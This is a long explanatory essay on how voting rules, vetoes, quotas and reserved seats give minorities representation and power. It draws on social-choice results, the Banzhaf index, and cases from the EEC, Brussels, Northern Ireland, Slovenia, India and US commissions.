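STV, cumulative voting and limited voting use different ballots, which makes it awkward to say what they have in common or to judge a new rule. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed a test based on who wins, for elections in which voters mark every candidate they approve of.

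With n voters and k seats, a committee provides justified representation if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate includes someone who approves a committee member. In the town, n/k is 100/9, about 11.1, so a group needs at least 12 members. (Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with the Droop quota, which would make it 11.) If the 75 approve the larger side's nine candidates and the 25 approve the smaller side's nine, an all-majority council fails because the 25 agree on nine candidates but approve nobody on the council.

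A simple procedure always passes the test. It elects the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves of that candidate, and repeats with the remaining voters. If 12 voters who shared a candidate were still unrepresented after nine rounds, their candidate would have had at least 12 approvals in every round without winning, so each winner must also have had at least 12. The nine rounds would then have set aside at least 108 voters, which is impossible in a town of 100.

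But the test is easy to satisfy. In the town, the procedure has set every voter aside after electing one candidate from the larger side and one from the smaller, so the other seven seats can go to anyone. A council with one member from the larger side and eight from the smaller would pass.

Extended justified representation requires more for larger groups. For every whole number ℓ up to k, if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, then at least one of those voters must approve at least ℓ members of the committee. A group needs at least 22.2 voters to qualify for two seats and 66.7 to qualify for six, so the group of 25 qualifies for two and the group of 75 for six. The ninth seat can go to either group, so a council split 7 to 2 or 6 to 3 meets the requirement.

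Proportional approval voting, which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in the nineteenth century, always meets this standard. Each voter gives a committee 1 point for the first member they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. In the town, a second seat for the smaller side adds 25/2 = 12.5 points, while an eighth seat for the larger side adds 75/8 = 9.4. A third seat for the smaller side would add 8.3, less than the 10.7 from a seventh seat for the larger side, so the larger side gets 7 seats and the smaller side gets 2. Aziz and colleagues proved that, among rules that score committees this way, no other series of weights always meets the standard.

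Finding the winning committee under Thiele's rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the numbers grow. Thiele also proposed a shortcut that fills the seats one at a time, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s. This shortcut can fail even basic justified representation once there are six or more seats. In one example with 1,199 voters and ten seats, 120 people agree on a candidate and get nobody on the committee. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) gave a fast method that meets the extended standard. Checking whether an existing committee meets that standard is still hard in general, but anyone can check the basic standard by counting, for each losing candidate, the supporters who have nobody on the committee.

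### Too small or too divided

Ten of the town's voters have no claim to a seat under any of these rules, even if they agree on everything. More seats would help, since a council of 19 would lower the Droop quota to six voters. But no parliament of normal size has enough seats to help a group as small as Slovenia's Italian community, which needs a seat reserved for it by name in the law.

Large groups can also fail to qualify if they don't agree on candidates. Suppose the 25 split into three factions of eight, eight and nine, and each faction approves only its own candidates. No 12 of them approve the same candidate, so justified representation doesn't guarantee them a seat. Under STV they would still win two seats if each faction ranked the other two factions' candidates ahead of the larger side's. Ranked ballots let voters combine their votes behind a second choice, which approval ballots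 allow only if voters are willing to approve candidates from other factions.

A minority that agrees only in part can also win less than its share. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 20 voters and ten seats. Six voters all approve one candidate, but three of them also approve a second candidate and the other three also approve a different one. The remaining 14 voters agree on nine candidates. Thiele's rule elects all nine of those and only the one candidate the six share, although the six are 30% of the voters. This outcome satisfies extended justified representation, because a group can claim two seats only if it has at least four voters who agree on two candidates, and here only three do.

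The phrase "at least one of those voters" leaves another gap. Suppose three of the town's 25 minority voters also approve a councillor from the larger side. A council split 8 to 1 now passes the extended test, because those three voters approve two members each and the other 22 are just short of the 22.2 needed to claim two seats. Thiele's rule would still choose 7 to 2, so the gap matters mainly when somebody uses the standard to audit a council chosen in another way. Aziz and colleagues considered a stricter version in which every voter in the group must get the full number of representatives, but some sets of ballots make that impossible.

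### Writing the quotas into the count

The alternative is to label the candidates and require a certain number with each label. In *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints*, Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a research meeting where at least 30% of invitees must be junior and at least 40% must be women. The organisers look for the highest-scoring group that meets both requirements. In *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017) use the same approach with a minimum and a maximum for each group. To make these limits proportional, they round the group's exact share of the seats down for the minimum and up for the maximum. The town's smaller side has an exact share of 2.25, so it would get two or three seats.

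A quota that names a group in law can protect it whatever its size. But the quota applies to the candidates' labels, regardless of who votes for them, so the majority can influence which candidates fill it. Ambedkar feared this would happen in joint electorates.

Constraints also lower the committee's total score, a loss that Bredereck and colleagues call the "price of diversity". In the town, nine councillors from the larger side have a total of 675 approvals. Replacing two of them with members of the smaller side lowers the total to 575, a loss of 15%. If the town were split 55 to 45, the same replacement would lower the total by only 4%. Celis and colleagues found in simulations that the loss was usually small, but its size depends on how far behind the minority's candidates are.

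Whether a quota lowers the score also depends on whether the score counts a voter's ninth representative as much as another voter's first. Adding up approvals does, so it counts each of the 75 majority voters nine times when they get all nine seats. Thiele's points count each additional representative for less. By that measure, the all-majority council scores 212 and the 7-to-2 council scores 232, so the same quota raises the score by 9%.

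Overlapping quotas are harder to meet. Suppose the law requires a nine-seat council to include at least five women and at least five residents of the south bank, but every woman who stands lives on the north bank. Either rule is easy to satisfy alone, but meeting both would take ten seats. In a test on real data, *DiRe Committee* (2021) found that meeting either of two constraints alone lowered the committee's score by about 1%, and that no committee could meet both.

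Even finding out whether a suitable committee exists can be difficult. Celis and colleagues showed that this is NP-hard when a candidate can belong to three or more groups, such as those based on gender, home district and opinion. Bredereck and colleagues found that it is also NP-hard with only two overlapping sets of labels if the rules can take unusual forms, such as requiring an even number of junior members. A computer can still search a short list of candidates for nine seats, but a large assembly may need looser quotas. Celis and colleagues suggest letting each group's share of the seats differ by up to five percentage points from its share of the candidates. A large assembly drawn at random would then probably comply, but on a council of nine, five points is less than half a seat.

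## When does a guaranteed seat give power over the outcome?

A proportional rule gives the town's smaller side two of the nine council seats. Those seats carry no voting power if motions need only a simple majority and the other seven members always vote together. They can carry a good deal if a motion needs more than a simple majority or if the seven disagree.

### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by how often its vote decides the result. Lionel Penrose worked out the idea in 1946, and John Banzhaf published his version in 1965. A winning coalition is any combination of members with enough votes to pass a motion. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. *Brexit* (2018) uses this definition to study how departures shift power among European states. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions to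 which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. Members who always vote together count as one member.

A bloc of seven and a bloc of two can vote in four combinations: neither votes yes, only the seven do, only the two do, or both do. If five votes are enough, the motion passes whenever the seven vote yes. The seven are critical in both winning coalitions and the two in neither, so their indices are 100% and 0%.

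If the council requires eight votes, a proposal passes only with the support of both blocs. Each bloc is therefore critical and has an index of 50%, although one is more than three times the size of the other. A threshold of six or seven would have changed nothing, because the larger bloc's seven members can meet it alone.

Now suppose that five votes are enough but the seven split into a bloc of four and a bloc of three. Any two of the three blocs can pass a motion, since even the two smallest have five votes together. Each bloc is critical in both of the pairs it belongs to. None is critical when all three vote yes, because the other two would be enough. Each bloc is therefore critical equally often, so the bloc of two has the same power as the bloc of four.

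The two also have power over the outcome if they vote together while the other seven vote as individuals. The seven can vote yes or no in 128 ways. In 70 of these, three or four vote yes, and the two then decide the result.

| How the other seven vote | Votes needed | Index of the bloc of two |
|---|---|---|
| As one bloc | 5 | 0% |
| As one bloc | 8 | 50% |
| As blocs of four and three | 5 | 33% |
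| As seven individuals | 5 | 25% |

The index treats all combinations as equally likely, but in politics they rarely are. If the four and the three disagree about taxes but both oppose drainage in the flood district, the two lose every vote on drainage, even though the index gives them a third of the power. The index is still useful for designing voting rules, since the people who write them seldom know which issues will come up. But it measures the opportunities a rule creates, and a persistent minority seldom gets those opportunities because its opponents usually vote together.

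### Luxembourg's vote

The standard real-world example of a vote without power is Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour. This could never happen, because each of them cast an even number of votes.

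Of the 64 possible combinations of states, 14 reach 12 votes, according to *Voting in the European Union*. Each of the three large states is critical in ten of these, Belgium and the Netherlands in six each, and Luxembourg in none. Belgium therefore had 14% of the power with 12% of the votes, while Luxembourg had no power despite having 6% of the votes.

*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) credits Brams and Affuso with what was probably the first academic proof, in 1976. By then the Community had admitted three more countries and changed the weights. Luxembourg had two votes out of 58, and a proposal needed 41. The four largest states had 40 between them, so Luxembourg could supply the missing vote, which gave it more power than before even though its share of the votes had fallen.

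The textbook story also omits that the 12-vote rule applied by itself only when the Council was acting on a proposal from the European Commission (*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, 2018). On other matters that went to a weighted vote, at least four of the six states also had to agree. The three large states had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg's vote therefore decided the outcome in one of the 32 ways the other five states could vote.

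The same article considers what would have happened if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had decided their position by majority vote among the three and then cast their five votes together. Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium. A small member can therefore gain considerable power from reliable allies, even if its vote would never decide anything when cast alone.

### Requiring more votes

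A supermajority rule, such as eight votes out of nine, gives the two councillors a veto. The rule is easy to write because it doesn't have to name them, but it also lets any two councillors block a motion, including two from the larger side who dislike a tax. If the smaller side had only one seat, the rule would have to require unanimity to protect it.

Whether a veto helps a minority depends on what happens when nothing passes. The 25 voters who object to cameras in the care home get what they want if the motion fails. The residents of the flood district want the council to build drains, and a higher threshold makes those harder to approve too. Their veto helps them only in bargaining, where their councillors can refuse to pass the budget until it includes money for drainage. The larger side can also refuse, leaving the town without drains or a budget.

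### Two majorities in Brussels

A double majority specifies whose consent is needed, so it avoids the problem of letting any two members block a decision. The parliament of the Brussels region has 89 members, 72 in the French-speaking group and 17 in the Dutch-speaking group. A government needs a majority in each group, which applies Calhoun's concurrent majority to language. Nine Dutch-speaking members, about a tenth of the parliament, can therefore keep a government out of office.

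After the election of June 2024, the parties took 613 days to agree on a Brussels government. The seven-party coalition they announced in February 2026 had 46 of the French-speaking seats and nine of the Dutch-speaking ones, according to Brussels Signal's *Brussels agrees on government after 613 days of deadlock* (2026). Those nine seats were a bare majority of the Dutch-speaking group, and four parties shared them. Any of the four could have ended that majority by withdrawing, even the smallest, which had at most two seats. One of them, the Flemish liberals, had held up the talks by refusing to take part, as Belga News Agency's *Brussels coalition talks resume as seven parties seek breakthrough* reported. The rule meant to protect Dutch speakers as a group had given great power to individual parties within that group.

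During the delay, the outgoing ministers stayed on as caretakers with little authority over the budget. The region, already heavily in debt, suspended investment projects and froze subsidies to charities and cultural organisations. But the double majority may not have been the only cause of the delay. De Ruiter (2026), in *Brussels government reaches coalition agreement after 600-day deadlock*, describes it as one complication after an election with no clear winner, and notes that Belgium's national government once took 541 days to form.

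Calhoun predicted that necessity would force groups that each held a veto to compromise. This eventually happened in Brussels, where negotiators shut themselves in a university building for three days when the region was, in one party leader's words, "on the brink of collapse". Calhoun did not say how much damage a community should expect before its groups compromise.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

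In Brussels the double majority applies to the choice of a government, while in Northern Ireland members of the Assembly can demand a similar rule for ordinary legislation. Under the 1998 peace agreement, each member registers as a unionist (broadly, a supporter of staying in the United Kingdom), a nationalist (a supporter of a united Ireland) or neither. If 30 of the 90 members sign a petition of concern, a bill needs more than a simple majority to pass.

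The measure then needs cross-community support, which means either a majority of everyone voting plus majorities of both the unionists and the nationalists, or 60% of everyone voting plus at least 40% of each group. Members who belong to neither group count only towards the overall total, so their votes have less effect on the most contentious decisions.

On 24 November 2026, a bill supported by 43 of the 73 members present failed this test, according to Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont*. It would have required the education department to plan for enough teachers and assistants in schools that teach in Irish. The bill was one vote short of 60%, but it would still have failed with that vote because the three main unionist parties all opposed it.

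The bill's sponsor, Pat Sheehan of the nationalist party Sinn Féin, complained that unionists had turned a protection for minorities against children who learn in a minority language. Irish Republican News' *Unionist veto recalls the Orange state* (2026), a strongly partisan account, presents the veto as a reprisal for Sinn Féin's part in protests against a Protestant parade. The education minister, a unionist, said he was already doing the work the bill required, according to *Projektligji për shkollat në gjuhën irlandeze pritet të bjerë në Stormont*, an Albanian summary of a BBC report.

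Whatever their motive, the procedure did not require the unionists to show that the bill would harm their community. *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority* (Emerson, June 2026) described how the same three parties had blocked a plan to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, with exceptions for the most serious crimes. It is hard to see why either community had a special stake in that plan.

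In another case, unionists forced a cross-community vote on a motion that proposed only writing to the European Parliament about observer status. Gavin Robinson, the leader of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), said that a one-sided majority should not settle such a significant issue, as The Independent's *Unionists unite to force cross-community vote on bid for EU ‘observer status’* reports. The unionists' argument was stronger in this case because Northern Ireland's relation to the EU bears on its place in the United Kingdom, the question that divides the two communities.

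The requirement also protects nationalists. In October 2026 the three unionist parties backed a motion to exclude Michelle O'Neill, the Sinn Féin First Minister, from office for a year over the same protests. The Irish Times' *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O’Neill* (2026) notes that the motion needed majorities of both nationalists and unionists. She was still in office when the schools bill failed in November.

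Reforms in 2022 made petitions of concern harder to use in the Northern Ireland Assembly. The signatures must now come from at least two parties, and the vote follows a 14-day consideration period. But members could use that period to stall a decision by submitting one petition after another. The procedures committee has proposed rules to prevent this, according to the Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*. The proposed rules also need cross-community support.

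The most damaging veto in Northern Ireland is resignation, which requires no petition. A unionist and a nationalist lead the government jointly, and if either resigns, the other loses office. Parties used this power to bring down the institutions, and by early 2024 Northern Ireland had been without a devolved government for five of the previous seven years. During those five years, neither community could pass anything.

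### Slovenia's narrow veto

Slovenia's constitution gives the representatives of the Italian and Hungarian communities a veto only over laws that exclusively concern those communities' constitutional rights and position. On everything else, their two deputies' votes decide the result only when the other 88 deputies are almost evenly divided.

This arrangement carries little risk of deadlock, since a dispute over bilingual schooling, for example, cannot hold up the national budget. But it protects the communities only from laws aimed at them. Read literally, "exclusively" leaves out a general law that closes small schools nationwide, even if the communities' own schools suffer most. A broader test would cover such a law, but it would also open many more laws to a veto, and somebody would have to judge how seriously each one affected the minority.

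### Saving votes for what matters most

A veto only lets a minority block decisions. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which let a minority win some decisions outright. Each voter gets a stock of votes to spend over a series of yes-or-no decisions and can save votes for the decisions that matter most to them. The method resembles cumulative voting, except that voters distribute their votes among issues instead of candidates.

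Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, explain the case for letting a minority win some decisions with a society of 100 people, in which a group of 55 always disagrees with the other 45. Each member of the larger group values winning the first, second and third issues at 3, 2 and 1 points, and each member of the smaller group values them at 1, 2 and 3. Under majority rule the larger group wins all three, for a total of 55 × 6 = 330 points. If the smaller group won the third issue, the larger group would lose 55 points and the smaller would gain 135, raising the total to 410. The groups will not reach this outcome by trading votes, because the larger group already wins every issue and would gain nothing from a trade.

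Suppose the town's council faces ten decisions, one of them about drainage. Each councillor has one regular vote on every decision and ten bonus votes to spend at any time. If the two save all their bonus votes for drainage, they can cast 22 votes on it. The seven have 70 bonus votes, and if they spread these evenly they have 14 votes on each decision, so they lose on drainage. To be certain of beating 22 votes they need 23, which uses 16 bonus votes. They have enough to do this on four decisions, so they can protect the ones they care about most but not all ten, and they don't know in advance where the two will use their bonus votes.

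Whether the minority can win depends partly on the number of decisions. With only two decisions and two bonus votes each, the two councillors can cast at most six votes on either decision, while the seven always cast at least seven. In general, under those terms, a majority more than three times the size of the minority always wins. The town's voters split 75 to 25, exactly three to one, so the smaller side can at best tie.

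Casella and her co-authors tested the two-decision version with 167 students at three American universities. In most sessions a group of three faced a group of two, and each student saw on a computer how many points a decision was worth to them. Under majority rule the groups of two would have won nothing. With storable votes they won about 15% of decisions when each student's stakes were drawn separately, and 20 to 25% when everyone in a group had the same stakes. The students often failed to play the best strategy, but they usually cast more votes when more was at stake, which brought the results close to the theoretical predictions.

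Casella and colleagues found mixed effects on total welfare, which they measured on a scale from 0, the payoff from deciding at random, to 100, the best possible payoff. Storable votes scored nearly 10 points below majority rule when each voter's stakes were separate, and about 2 points above it when members of a group shared the same stakes. So the efficiency argument is strongest for a minority whose members care intensely about the same things, such as residents of one flood district.

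These experiments used small groups of nearly equal size, playing for money. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used field data on how strongly people felt about real issues to simulate elections in which each voter had one bonus vote. When the minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15 to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and total welfare usually rose when it did. These results are encouraging, but the bonus votes did not decide any real election.

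Storable votes have a practical weakness if the larger side sets the agenda. It can wait until the two councillors have used their bonus votes on drainage and then propose to cancel the drains. To prevent this, the council would need a rule against reopening a decision until everyone had a new stock of votes.

### Powers that need no majority

A minority can also have rights that it can use without winning a vote, most commonly time on the agenda. In 2024, on the Northern Ireland Assembly's first Opposition Day, the nationalist SDLP, which had stayed out of the government, chose three motions for debate. The first called for reform of the rules that had let the government collapse, and it lost by 47 votes to 33. No ministers were present when the debate on it opened, according to The Independent's *Stormont Opposition motion expresses ‘shame’ at repeated devolution collapses*.

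In June 2026 the party used another such day to argue that the government's failure to agree a budget could mean 1,100 fewer nurses. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 29/06/26* (2026) records that the finance department had to respond in public, if only to call the figures speculative. Being able to raise a subject the government would rather avoid is useful, but the debate could not produce a budget.

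A majority that controls the timetable can also take debating time away. In Ireland's parliament in December 2026, the government cut short a committee's work on a bill to loosen the conditions for sending troops abroad, and members never debated 59 of the amendments, according to Reilly's *The 59 amendments never debated*. The opposition walked out in protest, but the main effect of the walkout was to save the government time. Business due to last until 11pm was over by 6.30pm.

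The right to demand an inquiry helps a minority more, because an inquiry can produce information the majority would prefer to keep private. Germany's constitution obliges the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. The committee can summon witnesses and obtain documents. The threshold matters as much here as it does for a veto. The town's smaller side has two of the nine councillors, or 22%, so it could not demand an inquiry under a German-style rule. After the 2013 election, the Bundestag's opposition held only about a fifth of the seats, and it could demand inquiries only because the governing parties agreed to lower the threshold for that term.

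The weakest of these rights is the right to publish a dissent, though even one person acting alone can use it. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the United States Supreme Court to reject racial segregation on trains. The Court came to agree with him in 1954, when it ruled against segregated schools. People remember Harlan's dissent because his side eventually won, but most dissents never become the majority view. Even his did not change the outcome for Homer Plessy, the passenger who had brought the case.

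## Do guaranteed seats change what public bodies decide?

Counting decisive votes shows what the holder of a guaranteed seat could do, but finding out what holders actually do takes field evidence. Simply comparing districts that elect many women with those that elect few is misleading. A district with many women in office may build more wells, but perhaps its voters already wanted wells and would have got them from male representatives too.

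Researchers therefore look for quotas that officials assigned without regard to what voters wanted. If officials choose the places by lot, those with a quota and those without will be alike on average in wealth, politics and everything else. Any later difference in their decisions must come from the quota, unless it is small enough to be chance. A fixed rule can work almost as well if it is unrelated to local politics. India has used several rules of this kind, and much of the best evidence comes from there.

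### Village councils led by women

An Indian village council covers about 10,000 people and looks after local wells, roads and welfare lists. Its head has no veto but is the only full-time member. In 1993, West Bengal reserved a third of ordinary council seats for women. Women won 36% of the seats but became heads of only 196 of the 3,324 councils, and in 1998 the state began reserving the post of head as well.

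Officials listed the councils in each district by an old serial number and reserved the head's post for a woman in every third one. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared reserved and unreserved councils. They studied 161 councils in the Birbhum district of West Bengal, 54 of them reserved, and 100 hamlets in the much poorer Udaipur district of Rajasthan, 40 of them under reserved councils. In Birbhum, they rebuilt the list and confirmed that officials had followed it. The reserved and unreserved villages were similar in the 1991 census. Every reserved council had a woman as head, compared with 6.5% of unreserved councils in West Bengal and 1.7% in Rajasthan.

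They used the requests that villagers had brought to the council over six months to judge what women and men wanted. Making a request takes effort, so it is probably better evidence of a person's priorities than a survey answer. The table gives each topic's share of all requests about public works, and what the councils then did over about two years.

| | Share of women's requests | Share of men's requests | Head's post reserved for a woman | Not reserved |
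|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal, drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
| West Bengal, roads | 31% | 25% | 41% in good condition | 23% |
| Rajasthan, drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired | 4.7 |
| Rajasthan, roads | 13% | 23% | 90% in good condition | 98% |

The evidence on roads is the most persuasive. In West Bengal, women asked for roads more often than men did, partly because women did much of the paid road-building work, and roads were better where the position of head was reserved for a woman. In Rajasthan, men asked for roads more often because they travelled to find work, and roads were slightly worse where the position was reserved. Greater diligence or less corruption among women heads can't alone explain this difference, because either should have improved roads in both places.

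The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. The gap of nine water facilities per village in West Bengal has a standard error of four, so the true gap could plausibly be from one to 17. Reserved councils were also predicted to build less irrigation, which made up 20% of men's requests in West Bengal and only 4% of women's, but they did not build detectably less.

Women heads seem to have acted on their own priorities, which other women in the district happened to share. Encouraging other women to speak up does not fully explain these results. In West Bengal, women had brought requests in 20% of villages where the head's post was reserved, against 11% where it was not. In Rajasthan there was no such difference, yet spending still shifted. Women heads also did not favour the particular villages where women had complained. Phillips's politics of presence and politics of ideas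 coincide here because women and men wanted measurably different things.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo also suggest why a guaranteed place for one group might please the electorate as a whole. Suppose possible policies run from 0 to 1, the median voter wants 0.5, and the local elite, who are mostly men, want 0.8. The council's policy falls halfway between what its head wants and what the elite want. A man who wants 0.6 then delivers 0.7, while a woman who wants 0.2 delivers 0.5, which is what the median voter wants. The data fit this explanation loosely. Spending in reserved councils was closer both to women's requests and to the combined requests of both sexes, but the link with women's requests held up better when Chattopadhyay and Duflo tested the two together.

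The experiment cannot show what India would look like without quotas. The reserved posts rotate, so a man who heads an unreserved council may know that he cannot stand next time and may govern differently as a result. Women heads also tended to be newer to politics and from poorer families. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found no sign that these differences explained the results, but the quota tends to bring in leaders who differ in these ways as well as in sex.

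### State legislatures and their budgets

The reserved seats for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes in India's state legislatures are much older and are not assigned by lot. The number of seats depends on each group's share of the population, so a simple comparison of states would confuse the effect of having more legislators from a group with the effect of having more voters from it.

Pande (2002), in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, separated the effect of a group's reserved seats from the effect of its population share by using a delay in the law. If a group grows from 15% to 16% of a state's population, its share of the seats stays at 15% until a census has recorded the growth and the state has then held an election. States hold elections in different years, so the change in seats reaches them at different times. Pande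 followed 16 large states from 1960 to 1992 and looked for policy changes that accompanied the changes in seats, after allowing for each group's current population, the state's income and nationwide trends.

The quota certainly changed who sat in the legislatures. In 1967, members of the Scheduled Castes held four of the states' 2,723 unreserved seats, and members of the Scheduled Tribes held eight. The quota seems to have changed policy as well. When the share of Scheduled Caste legislators rose by one percentage point, the share of government jobs reserved for the two groups rose by about half a point. When the share of Scheduled Tribe legislators rose by one point, the share of the budget going to tribal welfare programmes rose by roughly one point. These are large effects, given that the average state spent only 3 to 4% of its budget on such programmes. Pande's 2003 article has similar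 figures, 0.6% and 0.8 points.

More Scheduled Caste legislators brought more reserved jobs but no more welfare spending for Scheduled Castes, while more Scheduled Tribe legislators brought more welfare spending for Scheduled Tribes but no more reserved jobs. Total spending stayed the same, so the extra money for the tribes came from other parts of the budget, and some of it appears to have come from education.

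This design is weaker than a lottery because it assumes that a growing population does not itself change policy after the same delay as the seats. Pande checked whether migration between states could explain the results and found that it did not, but having only 16 states, with a handful of seat changes each, limits such checks.

### No visible gain for the reserved constituency

Even if Scheduled Caste legislators can win reserved jobs, Jensenius (2015), in *Development from Representation?*, found that thirty years of quotas had made no detectable difference to literacy, employment or amenities such as village schools in their constituencies, either for Scheduled Castes or for anyone else. She examined more than 3,100 state constituencies in 15 states, matching reserved constituencies with unreserved ones that had looked similar in 1971 and comparing them again in 2001.

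This finding counts against both the expectation that these members would direct resources to their own group and the prediction by opponents of the quota that inexperienced politicians would let their districts fall behind. *Caste quotas in politics and development outcomes*, Jensenius's summary for the policy website Ideas for India, adds that the quotas appear to have reduced caste discrimination in reserved areas and made voters more favourable to Scheduled Caste politicians.

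Matching can only make two constituencies alike in the ways that somebody measured. In 2026 a second team avoided this problem by using the formula that decides which constituencies India reserves. Within each district, the reserved seats go to the constituencies with the highest Scheduled Caste share. In 1971 the district of Ropar in Punjab had five constituencies and a Scheduled Caste population of 22.6%, which gave it one reserved seat, so the constituency with the highest share was reserved. A constituency just below the cut-off may have almost the same population as one just above it, so comparing the two is close to comparing constituencies that a lottery had divided into reserved and unreserved.

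Owens, Upward and Vinod made this comparison in *From quotas to classrooms*, using development figures from 2001 and 2011, and also found no effect. By 2011, most state legislators had their own funds for local projects such as streetlights and roads, but Scheduled Caste members still did no better or worse with theirs than other members.

Researchers found that reserved seats affected school enrolment in India. A national law of 2010 required private schools to give a quarter of their primary places free to children from poor families and disadvantaged groups. Many schools ignored it, and by 2013–14 only 29% of those places had been filled. In constituencies reserved for Scheduled Castes, private school enrolment was 1.6 percentage points higher among all children and 0.8 points higher among Scheduled Caste children. The most likely explanation is that the law gave local members something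 definite to demand, where their demands could make a difference. But the reserved seats also brought in more women and younger members, so caste alone may not explain the difference. The enrolment figures don't measure how much the children learned.

### Caste quotas in the village

Women heads changed what villages built, so heads from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes might be expected to do the same for their groups. Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, tested this in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar. Council presidencies are reserved in rotation, and in any given election some pairs of councils have a nearly equal chance of being reserved next. The researchers compared such pairs, using surveys of villagers and officials and spending records.

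The quotas made little difference. According to Kopas's brief on the study, *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, villagers from the disadvantaged groups were 1.6 percentage points more likely to report getting a job or benefit from the council when the presidency was reserved, with a standard error of 3.6. The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about nine. Spending on four welfare schemes did not change significantly either, but those estimates were even less precise. The study makes a large effect on jobs and benefits unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one, which other village studies have found. Ideas for India's *Social Identity* cites research from 2008 in which groups with a reserved post received more of the benefits meant for them.

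Party seemed to matter more than caste. Villagers who belonged to the council president's party were up to 30% more likely to receive a job or benefit. But party membership was not random, and people who join the winning party may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Dunning and Nilekani therefore also ran an experiment in which they read villagers a campaign speech by an invented candidate, whose caste and party they varied at random. Villagers were more willing to vote for a candidate who shared their party than for one who shared their caste, and they expected at least as much from a fellow party member as from a fellow caste member. Because the candidate was invented, the experiment could not measure who would actually receive benefits.

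### Why the Indian results differ

The level of government does not explain why quotas had stronger effects in some studies than in others, because results varied within each level. At the village level, quotas for women had clear effects, while quotas for castes had weak ones. At the state level, Pande found effects and Jensenius did not.

Those two state results may both be right, because they measure different things. When a legislature reserves more government jobs for Scheduled Castes, it does so across the whole state, so a family in an unreserved constituency benefits as much as a family in a reserved one. Comparing constituencies would show no difference even if the quota had helped every Scheduled Caste family in India. Literacy and employment also depend on many things besides who represents a constituency, whereas the head of a village council can have a well dug within a year.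 Researchers are most likely to find an effect of a quota when they measure something that the member decides.

Jensenius favours party discipline as the explanation, as do Dunning and Nilekani. In Pande's theory too, if parties could bind their members to a programme before the election, it would not matter who filled the seat, because anyone in it would vote the same way. Her results suggest that parties cannot bind them completely. Once between 1967 and 1972, legislators from the two groups voted together in the national parliament and defeated the governing party over whether it had carried out the constitution's safeguards for them. Jensenius interviewed more than 100 politicians, officials, activists and voters, and concluded that Scheduled Caste members who wanted to do more for their group held back because they needed their party to nominate them again.

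But parties also nominate most candidates for village councils, and women who headed those councils still changed spending. Perhaps a party has little reason to object to a well, which serves families of every party, but more reason to object to giving a job to one caste, since another caste then loses it.

Ambedkar's worry about joint electorates suggests another explanation. Scheduled Tribes live closer together than Scheduled Castes and are a majority in about half of the constituencies reserved for them, while Scheduled Castes are a majority in none of theirs. If Ambedkar was right, reserved seats should help Scheduled Tribes more than Scheduled Castes, and the evidence generally supports this. Pande found that reserved seats increased welfare spending for tribes but not for castes. Ideas for India's *Political reservation in India* reports that between 1960 and 2000 seats for tribes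 reduced poverty, while seats for castes had no effect on it. The explanation also fits seats reserved for women, who are about half the voters nearly everywhere.

Geography could also explain this contrast. A clinic can easily serve people who live close together, but it is hard to help people scattered across a state that way. Pande thought this was why Scheduled Caste legislators pursued jobs instead. Nobody can test Ambedkar's proposal directly, because independent India has never tried it.

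### Commissioners from the other party

A president can get around caps on party membership in American commissions by filling the other party's seats with its friendliest members. According to a 1976 report for a Senate committee, presidents of both parties had done this on two important commissions and had never chosen "bona fide, honest-to-God" opponents.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, checked the complaint against 578 appointments to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. To measure ideology without relying on party labels, they used campaign donations. They drew on a database that places nearly 15 million donors on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to +2 (most conservative), based on the candidates they have given money to. A Republican who donates to moderates gets a different score from one who donates to hardliners. Donations are an imperfect guide to what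 people think, but they are public and people make them with their own money.

In *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*, Feinstein and Hemel expected to find presidents getting around the cap, and for the early years they did find this. Jimmy Carter appointed moderate and even liberal Republicans, while Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush appointed moderate and conservative Democrats. This changed with Bill Clinton, whose Republican appointees were consistently conservative. George W. Bush's Democratic appointees were quite liberal, and Feinstein and Hemel note that Barack Obama's Republican appointees were on average more conservative than the Republicans Bush had appointed. Hardly any president got around the cap by appointing independents instead.

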